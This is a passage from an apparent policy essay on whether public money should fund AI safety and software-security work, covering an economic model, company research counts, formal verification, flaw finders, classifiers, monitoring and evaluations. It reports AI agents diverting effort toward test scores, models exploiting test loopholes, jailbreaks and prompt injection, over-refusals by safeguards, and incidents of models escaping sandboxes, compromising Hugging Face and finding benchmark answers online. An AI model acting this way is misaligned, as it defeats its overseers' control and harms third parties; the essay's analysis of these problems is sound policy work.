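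More diversion by agents throughout the economy has two opposing effects on how much each agent diverts. First, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable, which draws agents back to it. Pinter calls this effect price discipline. Second, diversion makes a common loss more likely. This is a disruption that destroys part of everyone's income, such as when an agent's unauthorised actions damage systems that many firms share. This risk lowers the expected profit from useful work but doesn't affect the test score, so agents divert more.

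When the risk of a common loss is great enough, the same economy can settle into very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity, depending on how much they expect others to divert. Prices therefore provide the least protection when a large common loss is already likely.

Pinter then asks whether firms install the right amount of AI capacity, and divides the gap between private and social returns into three parts:

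- The price part arises because expansion by all firms raises wages, which leads agents to divert more than any single investor expects.
- The incentive part arises because more diversion makes a common loss likelier, which makes useful work less rewarding and encourages still more diversion.
- The direct-risk part is the income that people can expect to lose.

If there is only one industry and the feedback from risk is not too strong, all three parts are negative and the market installs too much capacity. In Pinter's illustration, it installs 1 unit when 0.86 would be best.

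With two industries the result can reverse. Suppose software and electronic devices go into the same final product. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software companies' agents then earn more from useful work and return some of their capacity to it. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other. An extra unit of capacity changes welfare at a rate of −0.066 in the high-diversion industry and +0.011 in the other. These are units of utility with no direct money value, so only their signs and relative sizes mean much. About 94% of the gain from adding capacity in the low-diversion industry comes from prices, and very little from lower risk.

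Pinter varied how strongly the agents are drawn to their scores. Expanding the second industry raised welfare in 25 of 27 cases but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 cases where welfare rose, the gain from better-aligned prices outweighed the added risk. When buyers can easily replace one industry's product with the other's, expansion no longer reduces total diversion.

None of this is a good case for subsidising AI capacity. A government would need to tell the two industries apart, and Pinter warns that setting rates by industry would take precise measurement. A small equal charge on capacity in both industries raised welfare in all 27 cases, so a small equal subsidy would have lowered it.

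In Pinter's model, owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for work that doesn't function. One firm's checks make a common loss less likely for every other firm, which is an external benefit. But if all firms check more and keep their AI capacity the same, useful output expands, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the gain. Welfare can rise or fall overall. In the one-industry model, welfare does rise if all firms together shift a small amount of spending from AI capacity to verification. A verification subsidy might therefore do more good if it were funded by a charge on AI capacity rather than by general taxes, although Pinter does not test that combination.

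We do not know how strong these forces are. Pinter collected three sets of plausible values from each of four AI models. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, and the common risk adds little to it. Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory, and it does not measure how agents behave in real firms.

### What companies choose to study

Published research provides a rough check on the theory. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and considered each topic's commercial value to a company.

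| Topic | Papers | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful models |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 19 | Easier hiring and, indirectly, better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Access to high-stakes uses, fewer embarrassments |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
| Power-seeking (whether AI systems try to gain resources or control) | 3 | Little, since limits may make agents less useful |
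| Safety by design, such as formal proofs of behaviour | 2 | Little, and unlikely to grow much |
| Model organisms (small demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour, for testing safeguards) | 1 | Little, and unlikely to grow much |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Little, and unlikely to grow much |

The count broadly fits the theory, since companies publish most on topics that improve their products and hardly at all on harms that arise when different companies' systems interact. But Delaney and colleagues suggest that the interest in interpretability may reflect Anthropic's history more than commercial pressure. They also expect companies to keep much of their robustness work secret because publishing it would help attackers, so robustness probably gets more attention than the count of ten papers indicates.

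Outsiders may still need to work on topics that companies study a great deal. A company that designs its own safety tests has reason to make them easy to pass, and a contractor it pays may feel the same pressure. Delaney and colleagues therefore see value in public or philanthropic funding for evaluations no matter how much companies spend on them. Under the externality test, funding for independent evaluation can add something even when more funding for evaluation in general would not.

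Some forecasts in the table have held up better than others. By early 2026 Anthropic's alignment blog had published a post on replicating a model organism and others on related problems. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to help count the AI safety papers among all 55,794 that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, and found 2,328. Interpretability had the most, with 657, while multi-agent safety had 45, control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy had 9 and model organisms had 5. The count isn't limited to company research. It also leaves out the blog posts and preprints in which much safety research appears, so topics that are scarce at conferences may still be studied elsewhere.

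Safety papers grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders on a prepared list. This weakens the claim that safety research in general depends on special funding. However, the list left out ordinary research grants, which many universities rely on, so the work may still depend on public money.

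AI companies seem to do the least safety work on what happens after a product goes on sale. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI up to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. But only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers touched on how AI systems influence people's behaviour, and none studied addiction or attachment to chatbots.

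Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that studies the harm its product does may be collecting evidence for a lawsuit against itself. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the universities did little better, at 6%. Academics face a different obstacle, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. The companies do monitor those records for their own quality control, but they don't publish findings that rivals, regulators and researchers could use. A subsidy for monitoring alone may therefore pay for what companies already do, while one that makes the findings public would add something.

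Publication counts are a poor guide to effort, though. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to sort the titles of three companies' publications and found the safety share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Readers objected that the Anthropic sample left out the company's separate alignment blog. They also pointed out that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate what share of all the companies' research goes to safety.

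Averages also hide large differences between companies. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, gives failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, and ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment. Mistral came last of all, even though the European Union has gone further than most in regulating AI safety. A grant for risk assessment at OpenAI would probably pay for much of what the company already does. The same grant to xAI might change more, but it would also reward the company for neglecting the work.

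## Do tools that verify software or find its flaws qualify?

Insecure software has harmed third parties for decades, and AI has recently made two defences against it much cheaper. One is formal verification, the strictest kind, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof. The other is the automatic discovery and repair of security flaws, which works on almost any program but may miss some flaws.

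### What a proof guarantees

A tester runs a program on many inputs and looks for failures. Even a one-kilobyte file has more possible contents than there are atoms in the visible universe, so nobody can try them all. A proof covers every input. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

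Until recently, proofs took so much work that almost no software had them. The best-known exception is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that anyone can read and reuse in their own programs. The team turned 239 fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes, into statements to prove. For each one, Claude proved that the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input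 under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and Claude repaired some bugs during it.

The comparison with seL4 makes the new proofs look slightly stronger than they are. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, whereas a library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer. The new proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach, running one thread at a time on a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip. Most servers and desktops use x86 chips. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a whole x86 program, but notes that x86 is much harder to model.

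Errors can also occur in software that the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that the program relied on. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked.

The specification can be wrong too. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to allow. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. A computer can check the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. But the proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and models of the processor, and people have to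 decide whether those are right.

A public funder should therefore spend more on specifications than on proofs. Once experts have agreed on a specification for a common file format, anyone can use it to check any program that reads the format. Such a specification is close to a pure public good, and AI companies have no particular reason to write one for everyone.

### What flaw finders have achieved

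The largest public test of automatic flaw finding was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source projects without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they knew what there was to find. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15, according to DARPA (2024). *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, describes the final a year later, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours.

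In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. DARPA reports this as 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal. The rates for the final assume 63 planted flaws, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70, which lowers them to 77% and 61%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the teams supplied 11 repairs for real flaws. ARPA-H, the US health research agency, took part because hospitals depend on the same software.

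The average cost per task was about $152, but each success, such as demonstrating a flaw or repairing one, counted as a separate task. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real. That may still be cheap, since companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

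DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes over the two rounds, and teams had to release their systems to collect their winnings. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) says that DARPA released four of the seven systems immediately and promised the other three within weeks. Under the externality test, much of the public benefit came from this condition, because without it DARPA would have paid seven teams to build products that they could then sell.

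DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The public cost was at most about $17,000 per flaw, including the work of dealing with each project's maintainers.

Finding flaws gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, because a tool that reports nothing may have missed something. Repairs can also introduce new faults. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a post by the verification company Cryspen, suggests a way to combine the two methods. Proofs can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so that testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

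### Why companies spend too little on security

In "Why Information Security is Hard" (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that security often fails because the people who could prevent an attack do not suffer from it. When customers disputed a cash withdrawal, American banks had to prove them wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks there grew careless. American banks spent less on security than European ones and still suffered less fraud. Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft.

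In "The Economics of Information Security" (2006), Anderson and Tyler Moore stressed a second problem. Most buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so they won't pay more for the secure kind. This is an information failure, not an externality, and proofs could help because a buyer's own experts can run the checker.

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modelled a company's side of the decision in "The Economics of Information Security Investment" (2002). Suppose that a breach costs the company L and that its probability is v if the company spends nothing on security. In one of their two families of curves, spending z reduces the probability to

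v / (1 + z/d)^m

where d and m describe how well the spending works. The company gains most by spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of its own expected loss. We can then ask how large the best z can be as a share of vL, the expected loss without any protection. Its highest possible value is (m/(m + 1))^(m+1), which is 25% when m is 1 and 30% when m is 2, and which approaches 37% as m grows. Gordon and Loeb found the same 37% limit for their other family. They left open whether it holds for every reasonable curve, and Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that it does not, with an example in which the best spending reaches 50%.

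The best amount to spend is often far below the 37% ceiling. In an invented example, a breach would cost a company $1 million and has a 36% chance of happening, d is $10,000 and m is 1. The first $10,000 halves the risk. The company should spend $50,000, or 14% of its expected loss of $360,000, which leaves a 6% risk of a breach.

The sum includes only the company's losses. If the same breach would also cost its customers and other outsiders $3 million, the best amount to spend for everyone is $110,000, which lowers the risk to 3%. The extra $60,000 saves the company $30,000 and outsiders $90,000. In the externality test, p is 0.5 and e is 1.5.

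A subsidy could close the gap, but it would have to cover 75% of all the company's security spending. The government would pay $82,500 to get $60,000 of additional work, so a is 0.73. With a cost of public funds of 0.3, society would gain about $35,000. If the law instead made the company pay for outsiders' losses, the company would spend the $110,000 itself and society would gain $60,000, minus the cost of the courts.

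### Libraries that nobody is paid to protect

That solution needs a company to hold responsible. Much of the world's software depends on libraries written by volunteers who could not pay for the damage a flaw causes. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies began to contribute only after the flaw was widely reported.

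Gordon and Loeb's model explains why so many users pay nothing. Suppose 1,000 companies use a library, and each expects to lose $5,000 a year from its flaws. With the same d and m as before, a company's first dollar of spending would save it only 50 cents, so each one sensibly spends nothing. If they acted as one company, they would spend about $214,000 to cut their combined expected loss from $5 million to about $224,000. A single user that expected to lose $360,000 a year would spend $50,000 on its own, which helps explain why a company as large as Google offers free fuzz testing to important open-source projects.

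Germany has tried to fill this gap with public money. Its Sovereign Tech Agency, which grew out of a fund the federal government set up in 2022, pays developers for agreed work on open-source software that many products rely on. One project it has supported is Log4j, a library that records what a program does. A severe flaw in Log4j set off a worldwide scramble to fix it in December 2021. Programmes like this do well on the externality test, since nearly all the benefit goes to people who pay nothing and few others will fund routine upkeep. The agency still has to avoid funding libraries that a large user would maintain anyway.

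AI companies have recently weakened the case for subsidy by finding flaws for free. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found over 29,000 possible flaws in important software in six months, but its staff and partners could check only about 6,000. Anthropic also reported that in an earlier batch of 1,752 possible flaws that the models had rated high or critical, 1,587 were real and reviewers agreed with the severe rating for 1,094. The company now offers regular free scans to established projects that matter for security. A government would achieve little by paying for the same scans, although it might want scans that do not depend on one company's goodwill.

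Reviewing and repairing flaws is harder than finding them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and it recommends the service only to those that can keep up. Another report protects nobody if a volunteer already has 40 unread. Public money therefore does more good when it pays someone to repair flaws or rewrite a fragile part of the code than when it pays for more scans. The AI Cyber Challenge was a better use of public money in 2023, when no company was offering such scans, than a repeat would be now.

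Similarly, proving a program correct doesn't ensure that people will use the verified version. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that funders looking for lower-risk projects should support verification of widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. The plan matters because thousands of products may keep using the old version for years.

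### Do flaw finders help attackers?

SC Media reports that suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers have already used Anthropic's coding tool in attacks on about 30 organisations. Proofs are much harder to misuse than tools that find flaws, because a proof that a program cannot crash doesn't help someone who wants to crash it, though a failed proof may point to a flaw.

Some security experts think people exaggerate the danger. In a forum thread about *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the creator of afl-fuzz, a popular fuzz testing program, recalls that fuzzers found tens of thousands of flaws in critical software and writes, "We survived." The precedent is reassuring but not decisive, because a fuzzer reports a crash, and turning that crash into an attack used to take rare skill that AI now partly supplies.

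If attackers can already get an equally good tool elsewhere, another one adds little to h. This is true of the systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, which relied on language models that attackers could also buy. But the availability of other tools also reduces e, because defenders can get them too. The argument that a new tool adds little to h is weakest at the frontier, where one or two companies have a model that nobody else can match.

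Frontier companies have responded by giving defenders a head start. In 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing before selling similar abilities widely. A head start raises e and lowers h only if defenders find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes onto people's computers before attackers catch up. The unchecked reports suggest that defenders are short of people to do this. Restrictions also hamper honest researchers, as Anthropic has conceded about its own measures. Small open-source projects may be the least likely to get access to a restricted tool, even though they may need it most.

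Cryptography is a harder case. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because these flaws are mathematical, no update to a single program can remove them. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to switch to the quantum-resistant replacements, which the weaknesses do not affect. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the replacements in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

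The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Both claims are plausible, but the value of that time depends on how long the switch takes. A company with its own engineers may need months, and a hospital with equipment from dozens of suppliers may need many years. Until the last user has switched, the discovery is dangerous if it leaks or someone else repeats it. A public funder should therefore pay for such research only together with a plan for the switch.

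Verification would not have caught these weaknesses. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that the company's code correctly implements standard encryption methods. Such a proof rules out mistakes in the code but not weaknesses in the mathematics behind the standard.

### Private software, shared software and critical infrastructure

For software that one company writes and sells, neither kind of tool normally deserves a subsidy. Customers will leave a seller whose product keeps failing, and Microsoft verified its encryption code without a grant. Where outsiders bear much of the loss, making the company responsible for that loss gives better results than subsidizing three quarters of its security budget. Work that every company can use, such as specifications for common formats and open proof tools, is an exception because no single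 seller can charge for it.

Shared open-source software passes the test most easily. Public money should go first to maintainers who can check and repair flaws, then to specifications and proofs for small libraries that many products use. More scanning should come last for now, since AI companies offer it free. It would become a higher priority again if they stopped or if their scans neglected whole areas of important software.

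Critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals, falls in between. A blackout harms the public far more than it harms the power company, and customers can't switch away from an insecure water supply, so competition does little to protect them. But large operators can pay for security through their charges, and a regulator can require this without spending tax money. Public money adds most for small hospitals and water utilities that can't afford the work, and for components that many operators share. In both cases, repair and replacement should come before flaw finding, because industrial equipment often runs for decades and learning of a flaw doesn't protect an operator who can't fix it.

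## Do monitoring, evaluation and robustness tools qualify?

Proofs and flaw finders work on ordinary software, which people write line by line. AI models are trained, and developers often learn what a model will do only by watching it. Aaron Dorshow, an analyst at the US policy group ARI, argues in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* that research on making models dependable is a collective good that the market will not supply fast enough. The argument is too broad because it groups robustness, alignment and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) together. Some of these tools mainly protect the customer and others protect strangers, so it helps to sort them by who gets hurt when they fail.

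### Hidden instructions hurt the customer

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an AI agent that reads the text may obey them. Developers train models to treat such text as information, not orders. If this defence fails, the agent's owner may lose files or money, so customers care about it and sellers advertise it. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic presents the new model as its most robust yet on an outside test of these attacks.

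Strangers also benefit from a company's defences, but companies would do most of this work anyway, so subsidising one company's defences fails the test. It is less clear whether research on better defences passes. ARI points out that researchers have not found a defence that reliably withstands attacks, and companies keep much of their robustness work secret. A grant that requires researchers to publish could give every developer findings that the market would not provide.

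### Refusals protect strangers

A model that refuses to help build a biological weapon protects people who may never use the model. A user who wants the weapon would prefer a model that doesn't refuse. Honest users get no more protection than anyone else, and the model sometimes refuses their questions by mistake.

Anthropic defends Claude against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards) with constitutional classifiers, smaller AI models that read conversations and block harmful ones. The company trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written list of what it does and does not allow. For example, Claude may help with chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025)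 reports that this version used 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how they reduced the compute their safeguard uses. They first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one model that reads each answer together with its question, which stopped more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller model in front, which reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. Finally, they used a probe for the first check. A probe is a simple formula that estimates whether a conversation is harmful from numbers the main model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no compute.

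| Version | Extra computing | Cost to a company with a $1 billion computing bill | Serious breaches per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer (2025) | 23.7% | $237 million | 1.9 |
| One model reads both | about 36% | $356 million | 0.9 |
| Smaller model screens first | about 7% | $66 million | 0.9 |
| Probe screens first (2026) | about 1% | $10 million | 0.5 |

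We calculated the two middle percentages from the compute ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report. A serious breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last three rates are based on two, five and one breaches, so the differences among them could be chance, but there is no sign that the version using the least compute is weaker than the first. It also makes fewer mistakes, refusing 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

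Interventions became a bigger problem again in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model with more dangerous abilities. Its classifiers sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch, Anthropic said the model's safeguards acted in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified interventions, so it is not comparable with the 0.05%. The safeguards lowered Fable 5's score in independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told a reporter that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

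Anthropic then rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifiers, which cut biology interventions by about 85%. In September it cut cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60%, partly by letting the model look for software flaws.

Wrongful refusals also harm third parties, and this harm belongs in h. In August, Fable 5 still passed professional questions about drug development to a weaker model, which harms patients if it delays a treatment. Refusals also bring the company a private benefit by letting it sell a powerful model to the general public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has stronger safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2.

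### When safeguards get cheaper

The falling cost of classifiers changes what a government should do about them. Suppose a company with a $1 billion computing bill gains $30 million a year from running classifiers, third parties gain $100 million, and every version protects equally well.

At their 2025 cost of $237 million, the classifiers cost more than their total benefit of $130 million, so the government should neither subsidize nor require them. If they cost $66 million, society would gain $64 million, but the company would lose $36 million and would not run them without help. A $36 million subsidy would persuade it to run them, but raising that money would cost society about $11 million more if each dollar of tax revenue costs an extra 30 cents to raise. A legal requirement would provide the same protection without that extra cost.

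If the classifiers cost $10 million, the company runs them for its own benefit, so a subsidy adds nothing. A careless rival of the same size that gains only $5 million from them still won't run them. Requiring them would cost the rival a net $5 million and bring other people $100 million in benefits, and the careful company would lose nothing. So as a safeguard gets cheaper, the case for a subsidy first appears and then weakens, while the case for a requirement keeps getting stronger.

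Anthropic's conduct fits the last stage, since it developed the cheap version at its own expense. But the 1% covers only running the classifiers. Somebody also has to write the rules, produce the training examples and test the result, and Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newest version. A large company can spread the cost of that work over much more traffic than a small one can. If a government required classifiers, it could reasonably pay for a shared set of rules and training examples, which would make the requirement much easier for small companies to meet.

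### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Classifiers protect third parties only while the developer runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its files, so anyone can run and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that the developer is then less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Any lasting protection therefore has to be built into the model itself.

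The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model had become good at hacking without anyone intending it, because its training included security material along with general programming. Moonshot removed the security material. It then tested how many recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system the model could turn into working attacks within three attempts. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of them, and the released model succeeded on 81%.

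After the cuts, Moonshot's released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). This suggests that the cuts did Moonshot itself little harm, although a direct comparison with the uncut version would be better evidence.

The benefit to outsiders is small too. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but its predecessor, Kimi K3, had failed two thirds of them. Attackers can also download a more capable model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot says it does not want open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and its model meets that standard.

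Under the externality test, however, e is close to zero when one company acts alone, though it could be much larger if every leading open-weight developer made deeper cuts. A subsidy to Moonshot would therefore achieve little. A common rule would do more, but it would have to bind developers in several countries. It would also hurt defenders somewhat if Moonshot is right that open models help organisations check old software that nobody else looks at.

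### Monitoring protects the owner and outsiders

A monitor reads an AI agent's actions and often its written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). Hugging Face was a third party to the tests. OpenAI responded by putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning.

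The owner is also at risk, so it will pay for some monitoring, but, as with other security spending, it may spend less than is best for everyone. Making the owner liable for outsiders' losses would probably work better than a subsidy here too.

Customers also put less pressure on a company over the models it tests in private than over the agents it sells, because they can't see the tests and aren't the ones who get hurt. The risk to its own systems still gives the company some reason to be careful, but a requirement to monitor would probably add most in private testing.

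Monitoring customers for misuse is closer to refusal, since it mainly protects strangers and many customers dislike it. Anthropic kept all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* discusses this as a risk for businesses that buy the model. Anthropic has since worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. This reduces the burden on customers, but their staff may have less reason than Anthropic to look hard for misuse by colleagues.

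### Tests for dangerous abilities

Evaluators test for dangerous abilities by giving a model tasks a criminal might want done, such as breaking into a copy of a real program. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired biologists with AI experts to test whether the model could match human specialists in areas relevant to weapons. A company needs such results to choose its safeguards, so it will pay for many tests itself.

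Outsiders gain mostly when the results become public. Hospitals can then prepare for attacks that a new model makes possible, and other developers learn what to look for. But a company may not want to advertise that its product is good at hacking. Maier says Moonshot's comparison of its model with and without the security material is rare, and suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison. It costs little next to training the model, so developers' reluctance is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

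Independent testing cannot fully replace a company's own. The safeguards that cut Fable 5's science score also kept outsiders from measuring what the underlying model could do. Testing the guarded model shows what an ordinary user can get from it, but not what someone could do with a stolen copy. Governments can sometimes negotiate better access, and anyone can test open-weight models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities and published their findings (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), so banks and hospitals don't each have to commission their own report.

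Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Better testing methods would help every evaluator, including those who check a rival's model, and no company can charge all of them. Public money for independent tests and for research on testing therefore passes the externality test if the results are published. Money for a company's own tests mostly replaces what it would have spent, unless it pays for publication that the company would otherwise avoid. Compulsory audits are another way to get independent results published.

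### Interpretability

Interpretability has become commercially useful sooner than its reputation as pure research suggests. The probes in the newest classifiers came from interpretability research, and they cut the cost from about $66 million to $10 million for the company with the $1 billion computing bill. Anthropic also used interpretability methods to study Fable 5.1's internal reasoning before release. A leading company will therefore fund a good deal of interpretability itself.

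Much of the value still goes to others. Cunningham and colleagues published their training method, including the changes that made the probes accurate, so rivals can copy it. ARI notes that current techniques explain at best parts of a model's behaviour, which is not enough to certify that a model is safe.

Public support should go to research whose next result would not obviously help anyone's product, such as building tools that work on many models or trying to explain behaviour that no customer has complained about. A grant to a large company for making its classifiers cheaper would add almost nothing. The funder should also count any capability spillover in h.

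### Shared tests and incident reports

The best candidates for public money may be unglamorous ones, such as shared test suites. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarises a paper that the security company wrote with the research institute RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The experts rated shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response as the most cost-effective priorities, and found that the field lacks common tools of this kind. A company that paid for a good test suite would also be helping its competitors.

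Some shared tools already exist. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry for a Moonshot model older than Kimi K3, which passed six of nine attempts in a test for leaking its training text. Nine attempts are too few to reveal much about a model, but the test came from Garak, an open scanner that others can run with more attempts or on another model. Anzen Research (2026) published the full test logs from its audit of Kimi K3 so that critics could check the results, and invited Moonshot to reply.

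Open tests become less useful over time, because developers may train on them and models may look up the answers. During a cybersecurity test in the UK, Kimi K3 got out of its test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. A public funder should therefore publish the methods and some of the questions, keep the rest private and expect to pay for new ones regularly. This upkeep is easy to neglect because new test suites attract more attention than maintaining old ones.

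The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the same escape in its public monitor of AI incidents (OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026)). According to the entry, a configuration flaw caused the escape and no direct harm occurred. Other laboratories can use such records to check their own set-ups before something worse happens.

A company that reports its own incident bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while its rivals learn from the report without bearing either. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI after the July incident, when neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26, about five weeks after it disclosed its role, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released an independent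 investigation the same day. That case was famous and its victim had already gone public, whereas a smaller incident that a company discovers alone may never be disclosed.

A subsidy would do little to make companies report serious incidents, because reports cost little to write and companies stay silent for other reasons. A duty to report fits the problem better, perhaps with some protection for companies that report promptly. The state would still have to pay someone to collect the reports, remove details that would help attackers and send warnings to the companies that need them. This work would need only a small budget, and nearly all the benefit would go to people who would never have paid for it.

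## Do convenience features ever qualify?

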